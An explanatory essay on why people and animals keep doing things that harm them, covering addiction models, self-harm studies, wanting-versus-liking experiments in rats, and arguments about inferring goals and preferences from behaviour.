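*High-frequency ecological momentary assessment of emotional and interpersonal states* narrows the gap with hourly ratings from 73 adolescent girls, covering 52 acts of self-injury. Negative mood predicted the act, but it rose further in the following hour, and the girls felt less attached to their mothers. Any relief must have lasted less than an hour. Brief relief could still be what the person was after, and could be enough to keep the behaviour going, but the act would then have succeeded only for those few minutes.

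In *The Experience of Goals and Rewards in Young People Who Self-Harm*, a small interview study, all the participants said their goals shifted from the long term to the short term during periods when they self-harmed more often. Some described this shift as a way to survive, others as a search for immediate gratification. This fits Kopetz and Orehek's idea that people act on whichever goal is active. Self-harm can therefore serve a person's current goal while working against goals they held before and may hold again.

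The usual argument that drug use serves a goal is that people self-medicate, taking a drug to relieve a particular symptom. Some economists go further and treat addiction itself as the outcome of a rational plan. *The shadow side of motives* argues that self-medication does not fully account for severe, compulsive use. It proposes that researchers also ask about motives such as taking large quantities to erase all thought and memory, which is very different from having a drink to relieve stress. This may well describe some people correctly, but adding goals in this way can explain any case, so the new motive needs a test of its own. If a person drinks to escape her memories, she should drink more when something revives them, and less if treatment makes them easier to bear.

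## When does self-defeating behaviour serve no deeper goal?

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the best-known attempt to explain addiction as a rational plan, the economists Becker and Murphy claim that most addictions, even strong ones, involve people who look ahead, have stable preferences and do what is best for them over time. If they are right, an alcoholic's drinking serves a deeper goal, and he has accepted the harm that onlookers see in order to pursue it. Other researchers think that much of this behaviour serves no such goal, but they disagree about what goes wrong.

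### Addiction as a plan

In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker's past cigarettes add up to a stock that wears off gradually if she stops. The stock makes her worse off whether or not she smokes today, but it also makes today's cigarette more valuable to her, because going without has become more unpleasant.

| | Smokes this year | Does not smoke this year |
|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke last year | 5 | 0 |
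| Smoked last year | −3 | −12 |

The established smoker is worse off than the newcomer in both columns, but a year of smoking adds 9 points for her and only 5 for the newcomer.

Suppose she cares about each year 70 percent as much as the year before it. If she already smokes, never quitting gives her −3, then −2.1, then −1.47 and so on, which adds up to −10. Quitting gives her −12 once and nothing afterwards, so she keeps smoking. A non-smoker who foresees this will not start, because 5 points now do not make up for a future worth −7, which is 70 percent of −10.

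A bereavement might change that by making the first year of smoking worth 10 points. Starting now brings a net gain of 3, so she starts. When the grief passes she is an established smoker, and carrying on at −10 is still better than quitting at −12. She keeps smoking permanently because of one bad year, even though she foresaw everything correctly. Becker and Murphy think peer pressure in the teens or the stress of fighting in Vietnam can get people hooked in this way, though they note that most veterans gave up drugs after coming home.

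Patience would have protected her. If she cared about each year 90 percent as much as the one before, a lifetime of smoking would cost her 30 points and she would rather quit for 12. She would not have started even in the bad year, because 10 − 0.9 × 12 is slightly below zero. In simplified symbols, Becker and Murphy's general condition for a potential addiction is

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where σ is the person's impatience, δ is the rate at which the stock wears off, a is how much the stock adds to the value of another cigarette, and b is how steeply the damage rises as the stock grows. Impatience and quick wearing-off both make addiction more likely, because they make the future harm of a cigarette count for less.

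The model also explains some behaviour that looks like a loss of control. In the model, strong addictions end abruptly, because smoking now is worth much less to someone who will not be smoking later, and cutting down slowly only prolongs the unpleasantness. Binges can arise if eating increases both appetite, which changes quickly, and body weight, which changes slowly. A person eats more as her appetite grows, until the extra weight starts to discourage eating. Her appetite then fades, and she eats little until she has lost enough weight for the cycle to begin again.

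Becker and Murphy are less convincing about people who say they want to stop but can't. They compare these people to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and suggest that both groups are waiting for a way to make the benefits exceed the costs. Some smokers may be in that position. But the same reply would fit almost anything a smoker said about her habit, so the theory needs support other than its ability to redescribe regret.

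### The price test and the milk problem

The theory makes a riskier prediction, that a tax can change behaviour before anyone has to pay it. Suppose that a milder misfortune makes the first year of smoking worth 8 points. At present prices she starts, because 8 − 7 leaves a gain of 1. Now suppose she hears that a tax will take 2 points off every year of smoking from next year. A smoker's best option would then be to quit for −12, so starting is worth 8 − 0.7 × 12, or −0.4, and she doesn't start. A person who thought only about the present would ignore the tax until it arrived.

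Economists usually tested for rational addiction by checking whether people's consumption in one year rises and falls with their consumption in the next year as well as the previous one. Many reported this pattern for cigarettes. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the same method to national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges appeared to be rationally addictive too. Milk consumption changes slowly, so each year's figure is close to those for the years before and after, even if nobody is planning ahead. In their simulations, false evidence of rational addiction was likely whenever consumption was strongly correlated from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

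Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blame the paradox on the equation behind the test. The best plan must satisfy this equation, but infinitely many other paths satisfy it too, and nearly all of them diverge. Their replacement equation predicts this year's consumption from last year's consumption and from prices, including next year's price. They applied it to the same Canadian data.

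| Product | Estimated effect of next year's price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

An estimate within about two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance, so only cigarettes pass. This result is better for the theory than the original test's, but milk nearly passed too. Dragone and Raggi count an effect in either direction as a sign of looking ahead, since people may stock up before a price rise. With a slightly smaller standard error, the same estimate would have made milk look addictive again.

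There is more direct evidence that smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found the earlier price studies very fragile and instead looked at months when a state had passed a cigarette tax increase that had not yet taken effect. Consumption dropped after the announcement.

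At least some smokers take the future into account, but their smoking may not be part of a plan they would endorse from one year to the next. Gruber and Kőszegi built a model of smokers who look ahead but keep changing their minds. Dragone and Raggi point out that this model and Becker and Murphy's lead to equations of the same form, so consumption records cannot sharply distinguish between them. The difference matters for policy because, under Becker and Murphy's theory, a government should tax smoking only for the harm it does to other people.

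### Plans that reverse themselves

Hyperbolic discounting, which made a nearby takeaway more attractive than a better dinner later, can reverse a choice about money in the same way. Suppose a person values a reward at amount / (1 + delay in days). Her preference between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13 then depends on when she is asked.

| Day on which she compares them | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
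|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |

For the first week she intends to wait for the larger sum. From day 8 she prefers the smaller one, and on day 10 she takes it. At the start, she could have predicted everything that happened. If she had instead discounted every reward by 10 percent for each day of delay, she would have preferred the 100 throughout, including on day 10, when she would have valued it at 73 and the smaller sum at 50.

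In 1974 the psychiatrist George Ainslie reported that some pigeons will guard against a reversal in their own preferences. The birds could peck a key to get a small amount of food at once, or leave it alone and get a larger amount later. Most pecked it on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a second key, which the birds could peck earlier to prevent the first from appearing. Three of the ten birds regularly pecked this second key, but left it alone when pecking it did not keep the first key away.

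Three birds out of ten is a modest result, but it is hard to reconcile with a single consistent plan. A bird that wanted the larger meal throughout could simply ignore the tempting key. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model might pay for a clinic that makes quitting less painful, but she would never pay just to have cigarettes put out of reach. The fact that some people do pay for that is better evidence that their preferences conflict over time than any price series could be.

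Ainslie went on to describe self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. For example, a person might choose between a drink tonight, worth 60, and a clear head tomorrow, worth 100. With the same formula, the clear head is worth only 50 tonight, so she drinks. But if she faces this choice every evening and treats tonight's decision as a precedent for the next three, she has to compare the totals for all four evenings. Drinking is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15, or 125, and going without is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20, or 128.3. She now has a reason to stay sober, even though she is no more patient than before.

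The bargain depends on her expecting to keep it. If she is sure she will drink tomorrow whatever she does now, she weighs tonight's drink on its own and chooses it again. A single lapse can therefore do much more damage than one evening's alcohol, because it weakens her reason to hold out the next evening. This helps explain why people adopt strict rules that look excessive on any particular occasion, such as refusing half a glass at a wedding.

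The same thing can happen over a few seconds. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, Scott Alexander describes someone who browses the internet for half an hour because fetching a book he is enjoying would take ten seconds of effort. It would be odd to look for a hidden purpose in the browsing, since he prefers the book for nearly all of the half-hour and loses that preference only when he would have to stand up.

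As with self-harm, each of these choices serves what the person wants when she makes it. What is missing is a goal that lasts.

### Wanting what hurts

In hyperbolic discounting, the smaller reward is still pleasant when it comes. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addiction does not require pleasure. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems over-responsive, so that the sight of a syringe or a bar makes users want the drug more and more, while their liking for it stays the same or declines.

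How much an animal wants a reward could change without any change in what it has learned. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, treat the pull of a reward as m × V, where V is the reward's learned value and m is how far the animal is below the level it needs. If a cue for salt has a learned value of 0.5, its pull is 1 when the animal is badly short of salt (m = 2) but only 0.1 when it has nearly enough (m = 0.2). If a drug or cue affected the brain the way a rise in m does, wanting would jump at once.

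But a multiplier of this kind only strengthens an attraction that already exists. If V is negative, as it should be for something painful, a larger m makes the thing more repellent. It is therefore surprising that Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats approach an object that gave them electric shocks.

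Warlow and colleagues made nerve cells in some rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to laser light. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, and the laser switched on whenever the rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod. Rats whose cells did not respond to the laser touched the rod once or twice, then kept as far away as possible, and many kicked bedding over it. The rats whose cells did respond flinched at each shock just as the others did, but they came back. They took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and most of them chewed the rod. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five of these rats that they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times each in a 15-minute session.

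The shock seems to have added to the rod's attraction, rather than being something the rats merely tolerated to get the laser. Only 4 of 19 reliably worked for the laser when it came without a shock, and the rats were not attracted to an almost identical rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation magnifies the effect of whatever already stirs the animal strongly, good or bad, and that the circumstances determine whether that thing becomes attractive or frightening. When rats could not escape or control a shock to the feet, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer at the sound that predicted the shock.

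Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, reproduced the result and found that stimulating only the cells with one type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce it. Over the first three days, stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than 2 for the controls. They took 2 or 3 a day when the laser was off, and about 11 when it came back on.

This time, more than half of the stimulated rats would work for the laser alone, so the laser was a more plausible motive. But the others still took about 14 shocks a day. Any rat could also have had the laser without a shock by sitting close to the rod without touching it, and none did. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the laser was not the main attraction. Their comparison may slightly understate its role, because they ended a session after 20 shocks, which limited how much the two kinds of rat could differ. Also, only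 11 rats showed no interest in the laser alone. In the barrier test, rats in one of the groups crossed to a shock about twice as often if they also worked for the laser than if they did not, but with so few animals this could have been chance.

The rats wanted the rod, not the pain. Warlow and colleagues describe them sniffing closely around the rod and sometimes holding back a paw, as if trying to avoid the shock, until they came too near. By the test of steering, reaching the rod was a real goal, because the rats found a way over an obstacle to get to it. But it led to nothing else they valued, and they abandoned it soon after the laser stopped, which makes it a very clear case of a goal that served no deeper one.

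It is also a very artificial one, because no laser is involved when a person cuts herself. Warlow and colleagues suggest only that misdirected wanting might explain some self-harm. More ordinary mismatches between wanting and liking may not need an unusual brain state. Alexander gives the example of a new golfer who is miserable on most holes but keeps playing because of an occasional good one. Irregular rewards are very good at keeping behaviour going. He warns that this explanation is his own and that the scientists who study wanting and liking attribute them to two separate systems.

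### Not knowing what causes the harm

Some people keep hurting themselves because they have not worked out which of their actions is causing the harm. Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues study this with a computer game in which players earn points by clicking on either of two planets. Clicking on one of them also brings a pirate ship that steals points. A player who notices the connection can switch to the safe planet and lose nothing.

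In an experiment published in 2021, many players never switched because they had not connected the ship with their own clicks. They liked the gains and disliked the losses as much as everyone else, and they knew that the ship led to losses. The same group had earlier found much the same division in rats.

In the researchers' 2025 study, with people from 24 countries, about a quarter of the players learned on their own to avoid the planet that was causing the attacks. Nearly half did not, but changed their behaviour once the researchers told them which planet it was. The remaining quarter or so mostly went on as before, even after being told.

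The players who changed are the simplest case of self-defeating behaviour. They wanted points and had no secret wish to lose, and one sentence of information was enough to make them stop doing what lost them points. The players who carried on are harder to understand. Some may not have believed what they heard, and others may not have cared enough about points in a game to change a routine.

Learning from experience is hardest when the harm is rare. The group's 2023 study found that the stubborn pattern was more common when attacks were infrequent, even when they were severe. If an action does damage one time in ten, a person who tries it ten times has a 35 percent chance of seeing no damage. By the time it goes wrong, she may have settled on a reason why the action is fine, and one bad result is easy to blame on something else.

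### Old drives in new surroundings

In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy reported on rats that could eat only by pressing a lever during one short session a day. The researchers then added a second lever that delivered a pulse of electricity to the brain. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the session pressing the second lever, and some starved.

The short session explains much of this result, which people often retell as proof that pleasure overrides survival. A year earlier, Valenstein and Beer had let rats stimulate their brains around the clock with food always available, and those rats kept eating. Even so, a hungry animal that has one opportunity to eat and does something else instead is defeating itself by any ordinary standard.

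Animals evolved their drives in a world without electrodes, where pursuing whatever produced that signal presumably led to food, water or mates. The experiment produced the signal without any of these. Purified drugs may do something similar to people. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, set out conditions under which forming a habit is the best thing an animal can do. A readiness to form habits that is useful with foods could then cause great harm when the habit is for heroin.

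Like other evolutionary explanations, the mismatch explanation can be true alongside its rivals, because out-of-date drives have to act through something in the present, such as strong wanting or a taste that works like the bonus for palatable food. It also needs evidence that the same tendency does good, or at least little harm, in surroundings like those it evolved in. This is easier to check for a rat with an electrode than for a gambler, because it is unclear what in the ancestral environment corresponded to a slot machine.

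### Do people ever want the harm itself?

In all of these accounts, the harm is unwanted. An older idea is that some people seek it, out of guilt or a wish to fail. Baumeister and Scher found no clear evidence of this in ordinary people in their review, which used the following categories.

| | Desires the harm | Does not desire it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees the harm | Primary self-destruction | Trade-off |
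| Does not foresee it | Hardly possible | Counterproductive strategy |

One trade-off described in the review is self-handicapping, as when a student goes out drinking before an exam so that he can blame a bad mark on the hangover. The counterproductive strategies it describes include persisting with a hopeless project and bargaining so hard that the deal falls through. The review gives good reason not to assume by default that people who defeat themselves want to suffer, but it doesn't rule out that some do, since it concerned people without serious psychological disorders.

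The term "trade-off" covers two importantly different cases, though. Becker and Murphy's smoker and Ainslie's drinker both foresee the harm without wanting it, so both count as making a trade-off. But the smoker accepts the exchange and would accept it again, while the drinker rejected it that morning and will regret it the next day. Kopetz and Orehek's claim that harmful acts serve a person's active goal may be true of both, but only the smoker's act serves a goal that lasts beyond the act itself.

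In some counterproductive strategies, having the goal is itself the obstacle. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep keeps herself awake. A committee can spend so long agreeing on its targets that it has no time left to meet them. A developer who announces that he needs one last plot of land to finish a project drives up its price. In each case the behaviour aims at a real goal, so there is no need to look for a deeper one that the failure secretly serves. The remedy is usually to pursue the goal less directly, or at least less openly.

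### Telling the explanations apart

If we know only that someone keeps doing something that harms her, any of these explanations could be right. We can start to tell them apart once we can change something about her situation and see how she responds.

| Explanation | A sign that it applies |
|---|---|
| Rational plan | She cuts down when she hears of a future price rise, and would not pay to have the option removed |
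| Preferences that reverse | She chooses well when the choice is days away, and pays to remove the temptation |
| Wanting without liking | Cues or a change in brain state bring the urge on, though she no longer enjoys the result |
| Failure to learn the cause | She stops when someone tells her what is doing the damage |
| Old drive, new surroundings | The same tendency does little harm in conditions like those it evolved in |

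The same person can show more than one sign. A smoker who responds to an announced tax may also ask a friend to hide her cigarettes. That combination fits Gruber and Kőszegi's model, in which smokers plan ahead for a future self they don't trust.

If lung disease comes 20 years after a cigarette, hyperbolic discounting reduces its weight in the smoker's decision to almost nothing. The delay also prevents her from learning about the danger through experience, since she can't feel which cigarettes did the damage. Telling her the facts makes up for the missing experience, but it doesn't stop her from discounting the disease. This may partly explain why many people quit after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, while many others who had read the same news did not.

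An increase in wanting can also undo a bargain that would otherwise hold. When the drinker treated tonight as a precedent for four evenings, staying sober scored 128.3 points and drinking scored 125. Suppose that walking past a bar raises the pull of tonight's drink from 60 to 70, without making the drink any more enjoyable. Drinking now scores 135. To resist, she would have to treat tonight as a precedent for six evenings, or take a different way home.

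## Can every behaviour be explained by some goal, and how can such an explanation be tested?

A smoker's response to an announced cigarette tax is evidence for or against the idea that she is following a plan, because the plan implies something about what she will do next. Many explanations that appeal to goals imply much less about future behaviour. An observer who can choose any goal after seeing the behaviour will always find one that fits.

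### A goal for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a short recipe for finding such a goal. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for an action. Then define the agent's utility at each step as

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the agent would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise

Under U, the agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does anyway. Over 100 steps it scores 100, while an agent that behaved differently even once would score at most 99. Whatever the agent does therefore maximises U. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Alexander's robot, which fires at anything blue, also maximises a function of this kind.

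The recipe needs a small change if an action can end the run early. Suppose a machine always switches itself off on the first of three steps, for a total reward of 1. A machine that stayed on would get 0 for the first step, but could then get 1 on each of the other two, for a total of 2, by doing what the first machine would have done if it had still been running. Giving no reward after the first departure from the original machine's behaviour fixes this.

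Nobody can use U to predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent would do in every situation. The recipe works because it lets utility depend on the agent's actions and entire past. If utility could depend only on where the twitching creature ends up, and it ended up somewhere different each time, no such goal would describe it well. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but objects that it leaves out an important connection between coherent preferences and pursuing goals. The objection does not make it informative to say only that an agent maximises something, since that is true of everything.

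Philosophers made a similar complaint about hidden motives much earlier. Adrian Piper's chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* considers the theory that people always maximise the satisfaction of their desires, including unconscious ones. When someone does something that plainly harms her, a defender of the theory can say that the harm was only a side effect of satisfying an unconscious desire. The theory doesn't limit when an observer may bring in such a desire or what it may be, so one is always available. Piper traces this objection to a 1962 paper by B. F. Farrell.

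The same thing can happen with fully conscious desires. Piper describes Sylvester, who has decided that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet. Yet he finds himself writing poems, going to readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients. This troubles him, and he already regrets the money and the cruises he will miss. A defender of the theory might say that poetry must have moved to the top of Sylvester's list of ends. But if doing something is enough to move it to the top, nothing he does can conflict with the list. The defender might instead deny that Sylvester's poetry counts as action. Piper rejects that as well, since writing poems and publishing a magazine are clear examples of action.

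Sylvester's case is harder to settle than the twitching creature's, because he might have changed his mind. His poetry alone does not prove that he did, but if he had, we would expect his regret to fade and his plans to change, and he should be willing to sell the practice.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of watching an agent can identify its goal if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

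They describe an agent as a pair. One member is a reward function, R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if putting R into p produces the agent's actual policy, π:

p(R) = π

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for every R.

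Suppose an agent has sweet food within reach and can either eat or stop. It eats both when it is hungry and when it is full. Each row of the following table gives a complete explanation of this behaviour.

| Account of the agent | Reward when hungry (eat / stop) | Reward when full (eat / stop) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everything | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards are |
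| Perfectly rational | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants nourishment, errs when full | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher reward when hungry, the lower when full |
| Wants the reverse of nourishment | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower reward when hungry, the higher when full |

The first three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, can be built for any agent. The perfectly rational one uses Shah's recipe again, rewarding the agent for whatever it does. Most people would find the fourth account the most sensible of the five, but the behaviour supports it no better than the others.

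This is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, changes neither the best policy nor the agent's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. A single environment may also never force an agent to reveal what it prefers, but if the agent always chooses the best option, an observer can resolve that ambiguity by watching it in enough different environments. If the agent may be irrational, watching it in more environments only adds rows to the table, and every row can still be filled in.

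### Why preferring the simplest account does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that the degenerate accounts are about as simple as any account can be.

One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the policy from any planner and reward function that fit it, so no fitting pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair can be described with the policy and another short instruction, such as "reward whatever the policy does and take the highest reward". If the shortest description of the policy takes 1,000 bits and each extra instruction takes 10, every fitting pair takes at least 990 bits and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,010.

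A sensible account will probably be longer, because it has to specify where the agent goes wrong. In the table, the fourth planner needs a clause about fullness that the second and third don't. An account of a real person would need a great many such clauses. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. A full account of her would have to give the strength of the bias for each kind of product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

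Simplicity also does not distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, we can negate the reward and have the planner first reverse the sign. The two changes cancel, leaving the behaviour the same. So the explanation that a person wants health and pursues it imperfectly is only a few bits shorter or longer than the explanation that she wants illness and is very bad at getting it.

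Some people have tried to repair the simplicity rule. One could count the time a program takes to run as well as its length, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent account still does about as well as any other, because it takes only slightly longer to run than the policy. One could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard pairs, but an observer could still treat the agent as indifferent in half of its situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

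### The price of guessing wrong

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the agent's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If the true reward could be anything, then for every policy that a helper might choose,

largest possible regret of that policy ≥ ½ × largest possible regret of any policy

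Suppose a vet must decide whether to take the sweet food away, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to the animal. If she takes it away, the worst case is that this was worth −1 and leaving it was worth 1, for a regret of 2. The worst case for leaving it is also a regret of 2. If she tosses a coin, the worst case is still that one option is worth 1 and the other −1, but her average result is then 0, for an expected regret of 1. This is half the maximum, and no other rule can guarantee a lower expected regret.

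The bound describes the worst case. However much behaviour the helper has seen, that behaviour alone cannot rule out a very bad result, though helpers may usually do better.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, which they do all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what is reasonable to want and how it is reasonable to pursue it. In the sweet food example, these might include that hardly any animal wants to be ill, or that choices made when exhausted are more likely to be mistakes.

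Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that asking people what they really want is enough to identify their goals. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. They also disagree about what rationality requires. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, Slovic and Tversky found that different people defended different answers as the rational one, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Apparent mistakes could instead be treated as sensible choices for a creature with limited thinking power in the surroundings it evolved in. But this would identify people's goals only if they were roughly the same as evolution's, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that they certainly are not.

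Their result is tentative because the claim that sensible accounts are more complex than degenerate ones is a conjecture, which they support with examples and with the long history of failed attempts to define rationality. How simple an account is also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible account could be the single digit 0 and all of its rivals could be enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that no reasonable language would make the basic instructions difficult to write, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

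The theorem also has a more practical limit, because all of the fitting pairs predict the same behaviour. A zookeeper who only wants to know how much a mouse will eat can ignore the theorem, but it matters when she asks whether the mouse is getting what it wants.

The theorem also applies only to evidence from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens.

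If Alice were a program, we could look for her goal in the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above half. Another would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below half. These programs have different goals, although they act alike in this hand. Reading a brain is harder because nobody has labelled its parts, and even a program's labels could be wrong. In everyday life we would watch Alice play another hand, perhaps one in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would again rely on many assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

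An observer can often safely assume that an agent generally moves towards what it wants and plans in a similar way from one day to the next. Given these assumptions, the agent's response to a change in its situation can count against a proposed goal.

### Changing the value of the outcome

The lever experiments with sickening food depend on this reasoning, since they treat a rat that presses less as one that had been working for the pellet. But a rat might also press less because illness left it weak or made it dislike the whole apparatus. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson dealt with this by using two kinds of pellet, one that rats earned by pressing a lever and one that they received free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When the lever came back without any food, the rats that had learned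 to reject the earned pellets pressed less. All of the rats had been ill, so weakness cannot explain the difference. The rats must have known, in some sense, which pellet the lever produced.

Even this result does not refute the degenerate accounts. An observer could still say that the rats were indifferent to everything and had a policy of pressing less in those circumstances, but he could not have predicted the result this way without already knowing what the rats would do. The goal account led to a specific prediction, given the modest assumption that rats do not want food that has made them ill.

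The test is only useful if a failed prediction counts against the proposed goal. Suppose a rat presses the lever as much as before, and someone suggests that it must have wanted the exercise. That may be true, but it is a new claim, and it implies that the rat should press less if it has a running wheel next to the lever. If people respond to each failure by proposing another goal that nobody tests, the explanation becomes as empty as the appeals to unconscious desires that Piper criticised.

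### Choices under different budgets

Economists have a test that does not require naming the goal in advance. Suppose an animal has 10 lever presses a day to divide between food and water, and the experimenter changes how many presses it takes to get each.

| | Cost of one food / one water | What the animal takes | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 / 2 | 2 food, 4 water (10 presses) | 8 presses |
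| Tuesday | 2 / 1 | 4 food, 2 water (10 presses) | 8 presses |

On each day, the animal could have had the other day's combination with two presses left over. If it always prefers more food and water to less, its choice on Monday implies that it liked Monday's combination better, and its choice on Tuesday implies the reverse. No fixed ranking allows both. If it had taken 4 food and 3 water on Monday, and 3 food and 4 water on Tuesday, there would be no conflict, because each combination would have required more presses than the animal had on the other day.

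In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of choices fits some utility function that always favours having more if and only if the list contains no conflict of this kind, either between two choices or around a longer loop. The claim that an agent maximises such a function can therefore be false, unlike the claim built on Shah's recipe.

Without the assumption that more is better, any choices could be explained by saying that the animal was indifferent to everything, like the indifferent agent in the table. The assumption is reasonable for a hungry animal but doubtful for a full one, which may prefer two bites to ten. The test also assumes that the animal's preferences stay the same from day to day. A rat that was short of water on Monday and short of food on Tuesday could sensibly make the choices in the table, so an experimenter would have to bring it to the same state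 before each session.

Passing the test can mean very little. Suppose an animal always uses all 10 presses but divides them at random, with every division equally likely. There is one chance in three that its Monday combination was also available for 10 presses on Tuesday, and the same chance in reverse. A contradiction requires both, which happens one time in nine, so an animal with no preferences would pass this two-day test eight times in nine. Economists learned from milk that a product without addicts could pass a test for addiction. Testing over more days, with larger differences in the presses each reward requires, would make the test harder to pass by luck.

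An animal that passes a demanding version of the test has consistent preferences over food and water, but it might still prefer water for a bad reason, or want both for the sake of something else. Economists sometimes assume that people choose rationally, and infer what they want from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the assumption is often a good approximation, but warn that someone who fails to get something within her reach did not necessarily want to fail.

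### Comparing a goal with a rule

A proposed goal may fit the behaviour well and still add nothing, because a simple rule fits it better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They compare two kinds of account. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed table. An agent chooses, with occasional mistakes, the actions that best achieve some goal. If the two kinds of account are equally likely at the start, then after some behaviour

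probability of being an agent = A / (A + B)

where A is the probability that the agent accounts gave to that behaviour, averaged over all the possible goals, and B is the corresponding average for devices.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent accounts had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device accounts could use only two pieces of information: what was directly in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. That still allows more than 10¹⁴ different tables. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each account gave to the path, so lower is better. A difference of 7 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring account.

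| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" accounts for everything the second triangle does, although an observer might say that it "wants to avoid walls". Inefficiency alone does not show that behaviour has no goal. The fourth triangle wastes 30 steps but still counts as an agent, because a device without a goal would have been unlikely to find that balloon.

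Orseau and colleagues also tested a path on which the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When the agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent account scored 92.1, worse than the device account's 64.5 (lower is better). Letting the agent change its goal occasionally improved the agent account's score to 30.3. Allowing more changes carries a penalty, because the account must divide its probability among more possible paths. This penalty stops an observer from inventing a new goal for each step. A similar penalty on Sylvester's changes of heart would let us say that one switch from dentistry to poetry is plausible but twenty switches a week are not.

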